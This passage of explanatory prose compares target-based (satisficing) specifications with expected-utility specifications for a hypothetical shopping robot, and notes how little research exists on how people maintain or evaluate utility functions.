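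The shopping target applies to expected totals, so a robot that tosses a coin and buys either nothing or twenty pieces of fruit also meets it, which a reader could easily miss. The format still uses averages, but it averages each quantity separately and then checks whether the results are acceptable. Many plans usually pass, and Dima and colleagues use that freedom to add safety criteria that favor more conservative behavior. A reader then has to know those criteria too.

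If fruit goes up to €1.20, the robot can't meet the target, and the guarantee no longer applies until a maintainer changes the acceptable set. An expected-utility specification would still rank buying eight pieces against buying ten at the new price, provided its author had given utilities to those outcomes. But a target, unlike an instruction to maximise, limits how far a system will go in pursuit of a badly chosen number.

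There is little evidence about which of these formats people maintain best. In 2021, Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a utility function serves the interests of the people it affects, and no formal documentation of how designers evaluate one in practice. As far as they could tell, designers usually train a system, look at its behavior and adjust the numbers. They warn against this because it fits the numbers to one particular learning algorithm. The calculations above show that some revisions are simpler under the expectation rule, but they don't measure how often maintainers make mistakes or whether authors give the same answers if asked again a year later.
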